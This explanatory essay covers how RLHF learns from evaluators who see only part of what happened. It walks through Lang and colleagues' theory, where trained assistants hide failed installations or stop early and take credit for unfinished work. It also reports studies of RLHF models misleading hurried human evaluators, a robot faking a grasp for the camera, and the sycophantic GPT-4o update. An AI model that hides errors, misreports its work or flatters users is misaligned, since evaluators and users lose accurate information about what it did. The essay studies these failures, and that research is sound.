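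To generalise this, let h be a history, meaning everything that happened from start to finish, and let o(h) be what the evaluator saw of it. The evaluator's belief B(h′ | o) is the probability they give to history h′ after seeing o. If G(h) is the true return, the apparent return is

Ĝ(h) = Σ B(h′ | o(h)) · G(h′)

where the sum runs over every possible history h′. The beliefs can be any set of probabilities, sensible or not.

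### Why standard RLHF maximises the apparent return

When an evaluator compares two histories, they choose by the Boltzmann formula, with each history's apparent return Ĝ in place of the reward. A standard learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it uses the true return G in the formula instead. Given enough comparisons, it can calculate the difference in return from the choices, as with the train and the bus, but the result is the difference in Ĝ rather than G. It therefore learns Ĝ, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, and trains the AI to maximize Ĝ. As in the café example, more data doesn't correct the mistake.

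If CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and the evaluator's suspicion is also 50%, the average returns are as follows.

| Policy after the drivers | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator would be best off with an installation that shows its error messages, but training selects the one that hides them. The AI only has to try discarding error messages at some point during training and score better for it. It doesn't need any idea of what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues show that the argument also applies to direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model.

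### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can rate a history too high or too low. Lang and colleagues measure the two mistakes separately:

overestimation error: E⁺(h) = max(0, Ĝ(h) − G(h))

underestimation error: E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − Ĝ(h))

For a policy π, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the histories that π produces. J(π) is the average true return and Ĵ(π) the average apparent return. The definitions compare a trained policy π with a truly optimal policy π*:

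deceptive inflation: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π*)

overjustification: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*)

In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overrates the AI by more than they would overrate the best policy, which makes the AI look better. In overjustification, the evaluator underrates the AI by less than they would underrate the best policy, but the AI does worse at what they want. In *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates both with a child told to clean the house. If the child sweeps dirt under the couch, that is deceptive inflation. If the child keeps detouring through the living room so that the parents see the broom, that is overjustification, because the detours slow the cleaning and disturb the parents, who are trying to watch television.

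Under the paper's central theorem, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best.

The proof is short. If the evaluator overrates a history, E⁺ is the size of the mistake and E⁻ is zero. If they underrate it, E⁻ is the size of the mistake and E⁺ is zero. In both cases E⁺ − E⁻ equals Ĝ − G, so for the averages

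E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Replacing the truly best policy with the one that looks best raises Ĵ and lowers J, so Ĵ − J grows. This difference equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the overestimation error must rise or the underestimation error must fall. A higher overestimation error together with the higher Ĵ is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

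In the CUDA example, Ĵ rises from 3.5 to 4.5 while J falls from 3.5 to 3, which opens a gap of 1.5 between them. The whole gap is overestimation error, so this is deceptive inflation.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't limit their size or predict how often training will go wrong. "Deceptive" also has a narrow meaning here, which requires no intention and depends on a comparison with the best policy. Filan points out that an AI could give people false beliefs without counting as deceptive, provided the best policy would mislead them at least as much. Lang and colleagues give examples in which an AI looks better than it is while doing the best thing available, and others in which it looks worse than it is but could still have done better.

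### How much suspicion is enough

Write q for the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. A hidden failure then looks worth 1 − q(5 + r), and an open failure looks worth −4. Hiding looks better whenever

q < 5 / (5 + r)

The chance that CUDA installs successfully doesn't affect this comparison, because the two ways of installing it differ only when the installation fails. Training favours concealment unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a quiet log hides a failure when r is 1, more than 50% sure when r is 5, and more than 10% sure when r is 45. An evaluator who minds concealment only slightly, which means a small r, therefore has to be very suspicious to prevent it.

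Strong suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and q is 90%. The assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because an open attempt at CUDA returns −2.5 on average. But the evaluator reads a quiet log as a probable cover-up, so stopping looks worth −4.4 and a hidden attempt looks worth −2.86. The open attempt looks best, at −2.5, so training produces an assistant that openly attempts an installation it should skip. This is overjustification, because compared with stopping, the open attempt cuts the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return by 3.5.

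When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, the right policy is to stop, but standard RLHF doesn't lead to it, however suspicious the evaluator is. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success looks far better, so trying and hiding any failure always looks better to the evaluator than stopping.

In the paper's other example, a lack of output has the opposite meaning. An assistant installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing and a failed one prints an error. The assistant can instead turn on verbose logging, which confirms success with a long output that the evaluator would rather not read. Installing NumPy adds 5 to the reward, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and the long output subtracts r, which is again set to 1.

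With a 50% chance of success, a quiet attempt adds 2 to the true return on average, a verbose attempt adds 1.5, and stopping after Python adds nothing. If the log mentions only Python, the assistant may have stopped or may have installed NumPy quietly. If an evaluator assigns probability t to the quiet installation, they will add 5t to the return they estimate for an assistant that stopped. Stopping therefore looks better than a verbose attempt if t is above 0.3. For a chance of success p, the threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

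An evaluator with more trust than this trains the assistant to stop early and take credit for work it hasn't done. One with less trust trains it to produce long logs that nobody wants. No value of t makes the quiet attempt look best, because stopping produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of an error message.

If t is 0.9, the assistant that stops early meets both definitions. The evaluator overrates it by 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator would also have underrated the quiet attempt by 0.25 on average, and that error disappears when the assistant no longer installs NumPy. The behaviour therefore also counts as overjustification, because the formal definition is broader than the name suggests and doesn't require the assistant to justify anything.

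Filan suggests that overjustification can be reasonable to accept for the sake of caution, since people who worry about concealment may want an AI to take trouble to show its work. Emmons agrees that it can be seen as a burden that comes with caution. He adds that an AI may also have to spend some effort showing evaluators what it does before they can give it useful feedback.

### When the learner knows what the evaluator believes

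A learner that knows someone's false beliefs can sometimes still infer what they want, as with the man who bet berries on a coin toss. Lang and colleagues ask how far this works if the learner knows exactly what the evaluator sees and every probability in B.

The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix with a row for each log and a column for each history. In an invented example, histories a and b produce the same log, and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. History c produces a different log.

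| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log shared by a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Log of c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the true returns are 1 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. Multiplying the matrix by these returns gives apparent returns of 1 for the shared log and 2 for the log of c. Returns of 3, −1 and 2 give the same result, because 3 and −1 also average 1, so the learner cannot work out which set is right from any number of comparisons.

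If the learner settles on 3, −1 and 2, it will train the AI to bring about a, which is really worth only 1. Standard RLHF would have chosen c, the correct answer. A learner with perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs can therefore do worse than one that ignores them.

The general theorem states that a return function G̃ predicts the same answers as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with B · G′ = 0

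Here c is a constant and G′ must be a return function, meaning a sum of rewards for individual states. The condition B · G′ = 0 means that the changes average to zero for every log, as +2 and −2 do in the example. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant.

An evaluator can be uncertain about everything they see without leaving any ambiguity about the events' values. In another of the paper's examples, two events are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator identifies each correctly only two-thirds of the time. Knowing this, they value the two observations at 0 and 1. The learner can invert the matrix of these probabilities and recover −1 and 2, up to a constant, because the two observations mix the events in different proportions. Emmons explains that ambiguity arises when the evaluator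 always believes two outcomes occur in the same proportion, because their feedback then never distinguishes between them.

In the NumPy example, the learner can recover the true value of NumPy because returns must come from rewards for individual states. The evaluator can clearly identify an assistant that does nothing, one that tries to install NumPy without Python and fails, and one that installs Python and then fails to install NumPy. The difference between the returns of the two failures is the value of Python, and from it the learner can work out what stopping after Python is worth. The learner subtracts that amount from the apparent return of the quiet log and divides the remainder by t. If t is 0.9, the remainder is 4.5, and 4.5 / 0.9 gives 5, the true value of NumPy.

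No such calculation works for CUDA, because a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, and no other log distinguishes the two cases. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, their feedback shows only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. They could be worth 10 each, or 0 with error messages left on and 20 with them switched off. A learner that infers the second pair of values will train the assistant to hide errors.

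The learner also can't tell from the feedback how much worse a hidden failure is than not trying, because the two always look the same to the evaluator. Emmons suggests that it would help to let the evaluator see whether the assistant had tried, even if the outcome stayed hidden. If the evaluator then thought there was a 10% chance of failure after an attempt and no chance without an attempt, the learner could work out how much the possibility of failure had lowered the evaluator's rating.

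### Slightly wrong assumptions about beliefs

No real learner will know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors are tolerable as long as there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The double bars denote the size of a list of returns, and Q is a number that depends only on the true beliefs. Halving the error in the assumed beliefs halves the limit on the error in the inferred returns. A similar limit applies to the error in the value the learner assigns to any policy.

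The size of Q matters in practice because it can be very large when the beliefs come close to leaving some ambiguity. In the NumPy example, if t is really 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.95, it values NumPy at 4.5 / 0.95, or 4.7, which is close to the true 5. But if t is really 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.05, it gets 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, so the same error of 0.05 doubles the inferred value. The learner would then attempt an installation with a 12% chance of success, which isn't worth the risk at the true value.

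### The simulated test

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator and r set to 1. One learner used standard RLHF, and the other was given the evaluator's beliefs. The table shows what the assistant did after installing the drivers or Python.

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a quiet log | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the beliefs | Truly best |
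|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and accounting for beliefs led to the best policy in three. Only the two NumPy successes follow from the theory. Lang and colleagues attribute the third, the CUDA case with a 10% chance, to luck. The ambiguity remained, but the learner happened to settle on a harmless reward function. All ten training runs gave the same policy, so the luck probably lay in how this training method resolves ambiguity, and another method might resolve it differently.

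The researchers also varied r and the evaluator's beliefs to see when standard RLHF would switch policies. The CUDA results matched the predicted threshold exactly. In four of the NumPy settings, the assistant chose the long log where the theory predicted it would stop. This is probably because the simulated learner assigned a reward to each state, while the apparent return in this example can't be written as a sum of such rewards. The learner could only approximate that return, which would have made stopping less attractive than the theory assumes.

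These examples test the mathematics under ideal conditions. The learner received the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct histories, so there was no sampling error, and each example had only a few states.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real evaluators don't follow the Boltzmann formula, but assuming they do mostly makes learning easier, because the learner can then calculate exact differences in return from how often evaluators choose each option. Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they describe.

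They also show that having evaluators choose differently wouldn't always help. Suppose an assistant can do nothing, fake a repair or attempt a real one, and evaluators value only a successful real repair. In the logs, a fake repair looks exactly like a successful real one. A real attempt occasionally fails, and then it looks the same as doing nothing. If evaluators favour logs that show a finished repair, standard RLHF selects the fake, because it always produces that log. If they favour the other log, it selects doing nothing. Evaluators who see only the logs can't make the real attempt score highest, whatever answers they give.

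The proof that standard RLHF learns the apparent return requires each history to produce the same observation every time. Suppose instead that an evaluator notices a flaw in one of two histories only half the time. With β set to 1, let the gap in apparent return be 4 when they notice the flaw and 0 when they don't. They choose the better history 98% of the time when they notice the flaw and 50% of the time when they don't, which averages to 74%. A learner given only that average infers a gap of about 1.05, although the average gap is 2. The central theorem therefore doesn't cover evaluators who overlook things at random. The ambiguity theorem does allow random observations, provided the learner has access to what the evaluator saw each time.

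The assumption that evaluators assign a probability to every possible history is hard to defend for anything larger than these examples. Nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines considers every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling evaluators' beliefs about the features they care about, such as whether the software works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach.

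The model also leaves out what happens to people after the interaction, an objection raised in *RLHS* (2025). If the person in the CUDA example then plans a week's work around software that isn't there, the return doesn't include that loss.

The evaluator's beliefs also stay fixed while the AI changes. If evaluators knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, they could calculate how well it does on average, so the apparent and true average returns would be equal even if they saw nothing. In practice, their answers change the behaviour of the AI they are judging. With a suspicion of 50% in the CUDA example, they train an assistant that always hides its errors. Every quiet log then conceals a failure, so the right level of suspicion is 100%. Evaluators who realise this and train the assistant again will get one that installs openly. That assistant never produces a quiet log, so its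 behaviour gives them no reason to stay suspicious, and if their suspicion falls below 83%, further training will bring the hiding back. Emmons told Filan that he and his colleagues had considered choosing the evaluators' beliefs strategically to get better behaviour, but had not yet analysed how training could reach a good equilibrium.

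## Where have these errors been found in real data and trained systems?

The assistant that hides failed installations was a worked example with a simulated evaluator. To find the same error in practice, researchers have to show that real people lacked some fact or option and that a learner therefore misread their behavior. Evidence of this comes from robotics, language models, web search and health insurance, but its quality varies a lot.

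### A robot hand in front of the camera

One early case came from the same project as the simulated backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged it on video. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of an object so that it looked like it was grasping it from the camera's angle. Evaluators had trouble judging depth on video, so they approved of what looked like a grasp, and the system was trained as if they had approved of a real one.

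The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The lines changed what evaluators could see but not what they wanted, which suggests that the problem was their view of the scene. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the robot fooled people or how much the lines helped.

### Evaluators with three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a language model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students with Python experience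 had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and already knew the right answers.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

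| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the model's answers in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

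After RLHF, the model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotation, and it contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed all the evaluators' tests but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58%, but its error was easy to find.

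Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors, depending on the reward, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

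### What happened when the model could read the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found a serious problem with the question-answering experiments. Both reward models scored the answers without access to the passage. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so training could improve little except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

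They then reran the version with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the other changes but removed most of the text again, the model did little better than chance, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the passage, while the original drop in accuracy as reward rose also depended on the older model or its instructions.

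Chandna and colleagues found that the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and they suspect that a limit on program length encouraged dense code. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The original researchers told them that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions the restrictions. They accept that RLHF could teach models to mislead people but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

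This dispute also affects which mechanism the experiment supports. Lang and colleagues analyse a judge that can't see the relevant facts in their theory of partial observation, but the judge in the question-answering training was a reward model. The people with three minutes only evaluated the result afterwards, so their lack of time didn't distort the reward. The human results show that arguments from a model trained to satisfy a judge without the passage also persuade hurried people who have it.

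The programming experiment is closer to the mechanism because its reward copied a real limit on how evaluators check programs. Even there, the researchers wrote the reward by hand instead of fitting it to evaluators' verdicts. It agreed with those verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

### Search results that nobody looked at

Search engines learn from clicks, and eye-tracking can show which results a person looked at before clicking. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of 29 students who used Google to answer ten questions. Before clicking on the top result, the students had looked at the second result 57% of the time, the third 30% and the fifth 9%. A learner that treats every unclicked result as rejected would be wrong about the fifth result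 in roughly nine out of ten of these cases, because the student had not looked at it and so could not have rejected it.

The order of two search results matters even when people see both. In a second experiment, with usable recordings from 16 students, the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked.

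One group of students saw Google's top two results in swapped order. When the judges preferred the result shown first, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the second alone once. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked on the first alone 10 times and on the second alone 7 times. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in Google's ranking. Such trust is often reasonable, but the swap made it misleading, and a learner that didn't account for it would underrate the better result. The swapped group had only five students, but the same bias appeared on the unaltered pages.

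One remedy is to compare a clicked result only with the unclicked results above it, which the person has probably seen. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. But this method can only produce evidence against the existing order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that a learner trained on such evidence tends to reverse the ranking.

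Their alternative is to divide each click by the probability that the person saw the result. Suppose a result appears in N searches, a fraction p of people see it, and it is what a fraction v of them want. If people click on a result exactly when they see it and want it, then on average

clicks / p = (N · p · v) / p = N · v

In an invented example with 1,000 searches, everyone sees result A at the top and 30% want it, so it gets 300 clicks. Only 20% see result B in fifth place, but 60% want it, so it gets 120 clicks. Raw clicks put A ahead. Weighting divides each result's clicks by the share of searchers who saw it, which leaves A at 300 but raises B to 120 / 0.2 = 600, correctly putting B ahead.

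To estimate p, the researchers move the top result to another position for a random sample of searches and measure how far its click rate falls. The result hasn't changed, so the fall reflects its position. They did this for a week on a search engine for scientific articles. People were about 12% as likely to look at a result in the lowest positions tested as in the top position. A ranking trained with these weights on 21 days of clicks did significantly better with live users than the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

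In tests with simulated clicks, the unweighted learner, which ignored position, hardly improved with more data, as in the café example. The weighted learner approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance ratings. But with little data the unweighted learner did better, because a few clicks on rarely seen results can dominate the weighted total.

The weights need not be exact, but overestimating a small p is safer than underestimating it. An estimate that 50% of people see result B gives it a total of 240, which is still too low but closer to 600 than the raw 120. An estimate of 5% gives a total of 2,400, which is more than the number of searches. The basic method also assumes that people judge a result the same way wherever they see it, so it doesn't account for people's trust in the ranking.

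Results from the Chinese search engine Baidu are less encouraging. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, note that in the original experiments on Baidu clicks, none of four corrections for position beat a method that made no correction. According to *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), such corrections often fail when the existing ranking is already good. Relevant results are then mostly at the top, so it is hard to tell from clicks alone whether people chose a result for its content or its position. Randomly swapping results would separate the two effects, but ordinary click records don't include such swaps. The 2025 paper's method outperformed the earlier corrections on the Baidu data, as measured by separate relevance ratings, so the earlier failures reflect how hard the bias is to correct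 and aren't evidence that there was none.

### Employees who misunderstood their insurance

Economists who study health insurance often use the plans people choose to estimate how much those people dislike risk. *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, working paper 2013; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2015) tested what happens to these estimates when the model assumes that people understand their options.

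One study examined a firm with more than 50,000 employees that offered a comprehensive health plan and a plan with a lower premium that left employees to pay more of their own medical costs. Both covered the same doctors and treatments. Many employees chose the comprehensive plan even though they could have expected to save a substantial amount with the other one, at little extra risk. A model that assumes they knew this can fit their choices only by treating them as very averse to risk.

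Handel and Kolstad sent a survey to a random sample of 4,500 employees and linked the answers to each person's plan and medical claims. About 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Both groups were much more likely to choose that plan than people who knew access was the same.

The researchers then fitted a series of models. The table shows each estimate of risk aversion as the loss at which the average employee would be indifferent to taking a gamble with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing that amount. For someone who didn't mind risk, that loss would be $1,000. The last column shows the estimated harm per person from the extra risk if the firm offered only the cheaper plan.

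| What the model allows for | Acceptable loss | Harm from extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | $367 | $511 |
| Risk aversion and a tendency to keep last year's plan | $812 | $148 |
| All of the above, plus poor information and expected hassle | $913 | $62 |

Most of the fall in estimated risk aversion comes from allowing for people's tendency to keep the plan they have. The fairest measure of the effect of poor information is the step from $812 to $913, although it also includes the time and trouble that employees expected from the cheaper plan. This step still more than halves the estimated harm.

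A difference of this size could change a firm's decision. Higher charges make people use less medical care, and the firm can weigh those savings against the harm from extra risk. In the model that leaves out poor information, offering only the cheaper plan is worthwhile if a 10% rise in the price of care reduces its use by at least 2.8%. In the full model, the threshold is about 1.8%, which matches the response found in the earlier RAND Health Insurance Experiment. The firm later dropped the comprehensive plan.

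The study did not randomise employees' beliefs, and it surveyed them after they had chosen a plan. Some may have learned about their plan by using it, or formed beliefs that justified their choice. Handel and Kolstad checked for both problems. They also warn that the direction of the error depends on the setting. If employees had instead believed that the cheaper plan gave better access, assuming they had full knowledge could have made them look less risk-averse than they were.

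### Users who liked being flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model three days after finishing its release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

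Whether this is a case of mistaken beliefs depends on why users approved. Suppose the model praises a user's business plan despite a serious flaw. If the user gives a thumbs-up because they now think the plan is sound, the rating is based on a false belief, like that of the evaluator who reads a log with the errors removed. But the user may know that the plan is weak and enjoy the encouragement anyway. The rating then accurately reflects what they liked, and the learner errs by treating a moment's enjoyment as everything they value, which is closer to the doughnut example than to the closed café.

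OpenAI's account doesn't establish which of these happened. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This supports the view that immediate approval was a poor guide to longer-term satisfaction. Neither account reports a test of whether users had mistaken false or bad answers for good ones. Users might have rated the same answers differently once they knew how the advice had turned out, but checking this would require collecting feedback later.

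It is also uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI is clearer that releasing the update was a mistake. A small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on their approval even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

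### Which cases establish the mechanism

To show this error convincingly, a study must measure what people knew or saw separately from the behaviour the learner interprets, and show that the learner reached a wrong conclusion because it was mistaken about what they knew or saw. By this standard, the best evidence comes from outside RLHF.

| Case | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on search results | Strong | Eye-tracking recorded what people saw, and random swaps measured the effect of position |
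| Health insurance | Fairly strong | A survey measured beliefs, and including them changed the inferred preference, but nobody varied the beliefs at random |
| Robot hand | Suggestive | Better depth cues dealt with the problem, but OpenAI reports a single example without figures |
| Programs after RLHF | Suggestive | The reward copied evaluators' limited tests, but researchers wrote it by hand, and cut-off text may have added to the effect |
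| Answers about passages after RLHF | Weak | Evaluators made more errors, but the training reward came from models that couldn't see the passage |
| GPT-4o update | Not established | Users may have knowingly preferred praise |

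## Can values be separated from ignorance and error by behaviour alone?

Users who gave a thumbs-up to GPT-4o's flattery may have believed the praise, or they may have known better and enjoyed it anyway. More ratings of the same kind would not show which. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't infer a person's values even from a complete record of their behaviour, unless it also assumes something about how that person turns values into actions.

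### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner covers everything that affects behaviour apart from values, including false beliefs, forgetfulness, temptation and lack of skill. The walker who likes café A but thinks it is closed has a reward function that favours A and a planner that leads to B. A behavioural model is the learner's guess at the planner. The learner observes only the policy π and has to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it.

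Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning and tea every afternoon, and the choice of drink has no later effects. There are two states, morning and afternoon, and two actions. The table gives the rewards in three pairs that all produce this behaviour.

| Planner | Coffee in the morning | Tea in the morning | Coffee in the afternoon | Tea in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
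| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: has coffee, then tea, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that assumes the person is rational will bring coffee in the morning. If it assumes they are anti-rational, it will bring tea, because it thinks they always make the worse choice. If it assumes they are indifferent, it has no reason to bring anything. Another year of observation wouldn't show which assumption is right, because all three pairs predict the same drinks with certainty.

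The theorem generalises this example. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. So even a learner that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function.

An assistant also can't remove the risk by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that if every reward function remains possible, any policy the assistant follows could have at least half of the largest possible regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. An assistant that always brings coffee in the morning could lose 2 each time, if coffee is worth −1 and tea is worth 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule can guarantee a lower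 expected loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

Few people would take the anti-rational explanation seriously. When far-fetched theories fit the data, scientists often prefer simpler ones that also fit, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

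Their argument starts from the fact that running p on R computes the behaviour for any pair that fits it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A program that contains that description needs only a few more lines to produce a pair like those in the table. For the indifferent pair, it returns the behaviour and sets all rewards to zero. For the rational pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits the behaviour can be.

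A program can also turn any pair of planner and reward function into its opposite by reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner reverse it back. The right reward function and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.

Suppose a learner halves a pair's prior probability for every extra bit of length. If the right pair is 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it are about a million to one. No observation can change these odds, because both pairs predict the behaviour perfectly. In a talk on the result, Armstrong says the simplest explanations tend to make people fully rational, so that every decision is the best they could have made. On that view, Alice put off her paper because doing so was best.

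These proofs apply to programming languages in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right pair, and choosing the simplest pair would then give the right one. Researchers have not settled which languages count as reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They don't prove it, because "right" here means in line with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has defined formally. Their evidence is that these judgements contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect.

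Even if the conjecture is false, preferring simpler explanations gives the learner little help. Suppose the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is to write down their true values and true biases. The program for the indifferent planner could include both, use them to work out the behaviour, and still set the rewards to zero. The right pair would be at most slightly simpler, and more data could never increase that advantage.

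The theorem doesn't rule out inferring values. People regularly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour.

### When the person makes no mistakes

Economists and philosophers have long known that a similar problem arises even with perfectly rational people. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would lose her $10,000 if he recovers and gain her $90,000 if he doesn't.

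If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. Let w be how many times more it is worth in that case, and q the probability she gives to his recovery. Her indifference means that

q · 10,000 · w = (1 − q) · 90,000

so q = 9 / (9 + w). If w is 3, she thinks he has a 75% chance, and if w is 9, she thinks he has a 50% chance. Her choices depend only on each outcome's probability multiplied by the value of money in that outcome, so no bet on his recovery can separate the two. This is the problem of state-dependent utility, in which the value of something depends on the state of the world.

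Letters between the decision theorists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann contain a similar example. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach. The usual solution has been to assume that money is worth the same in every state.

Bets can badly mislead an observer about a person's beliefs when the value of money to that person depends on the outcome. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli imagines an expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election, but who considers his victory such a disaster that money would mean nothing to her if it happened. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and an observer might conclude that she expects him to lose.

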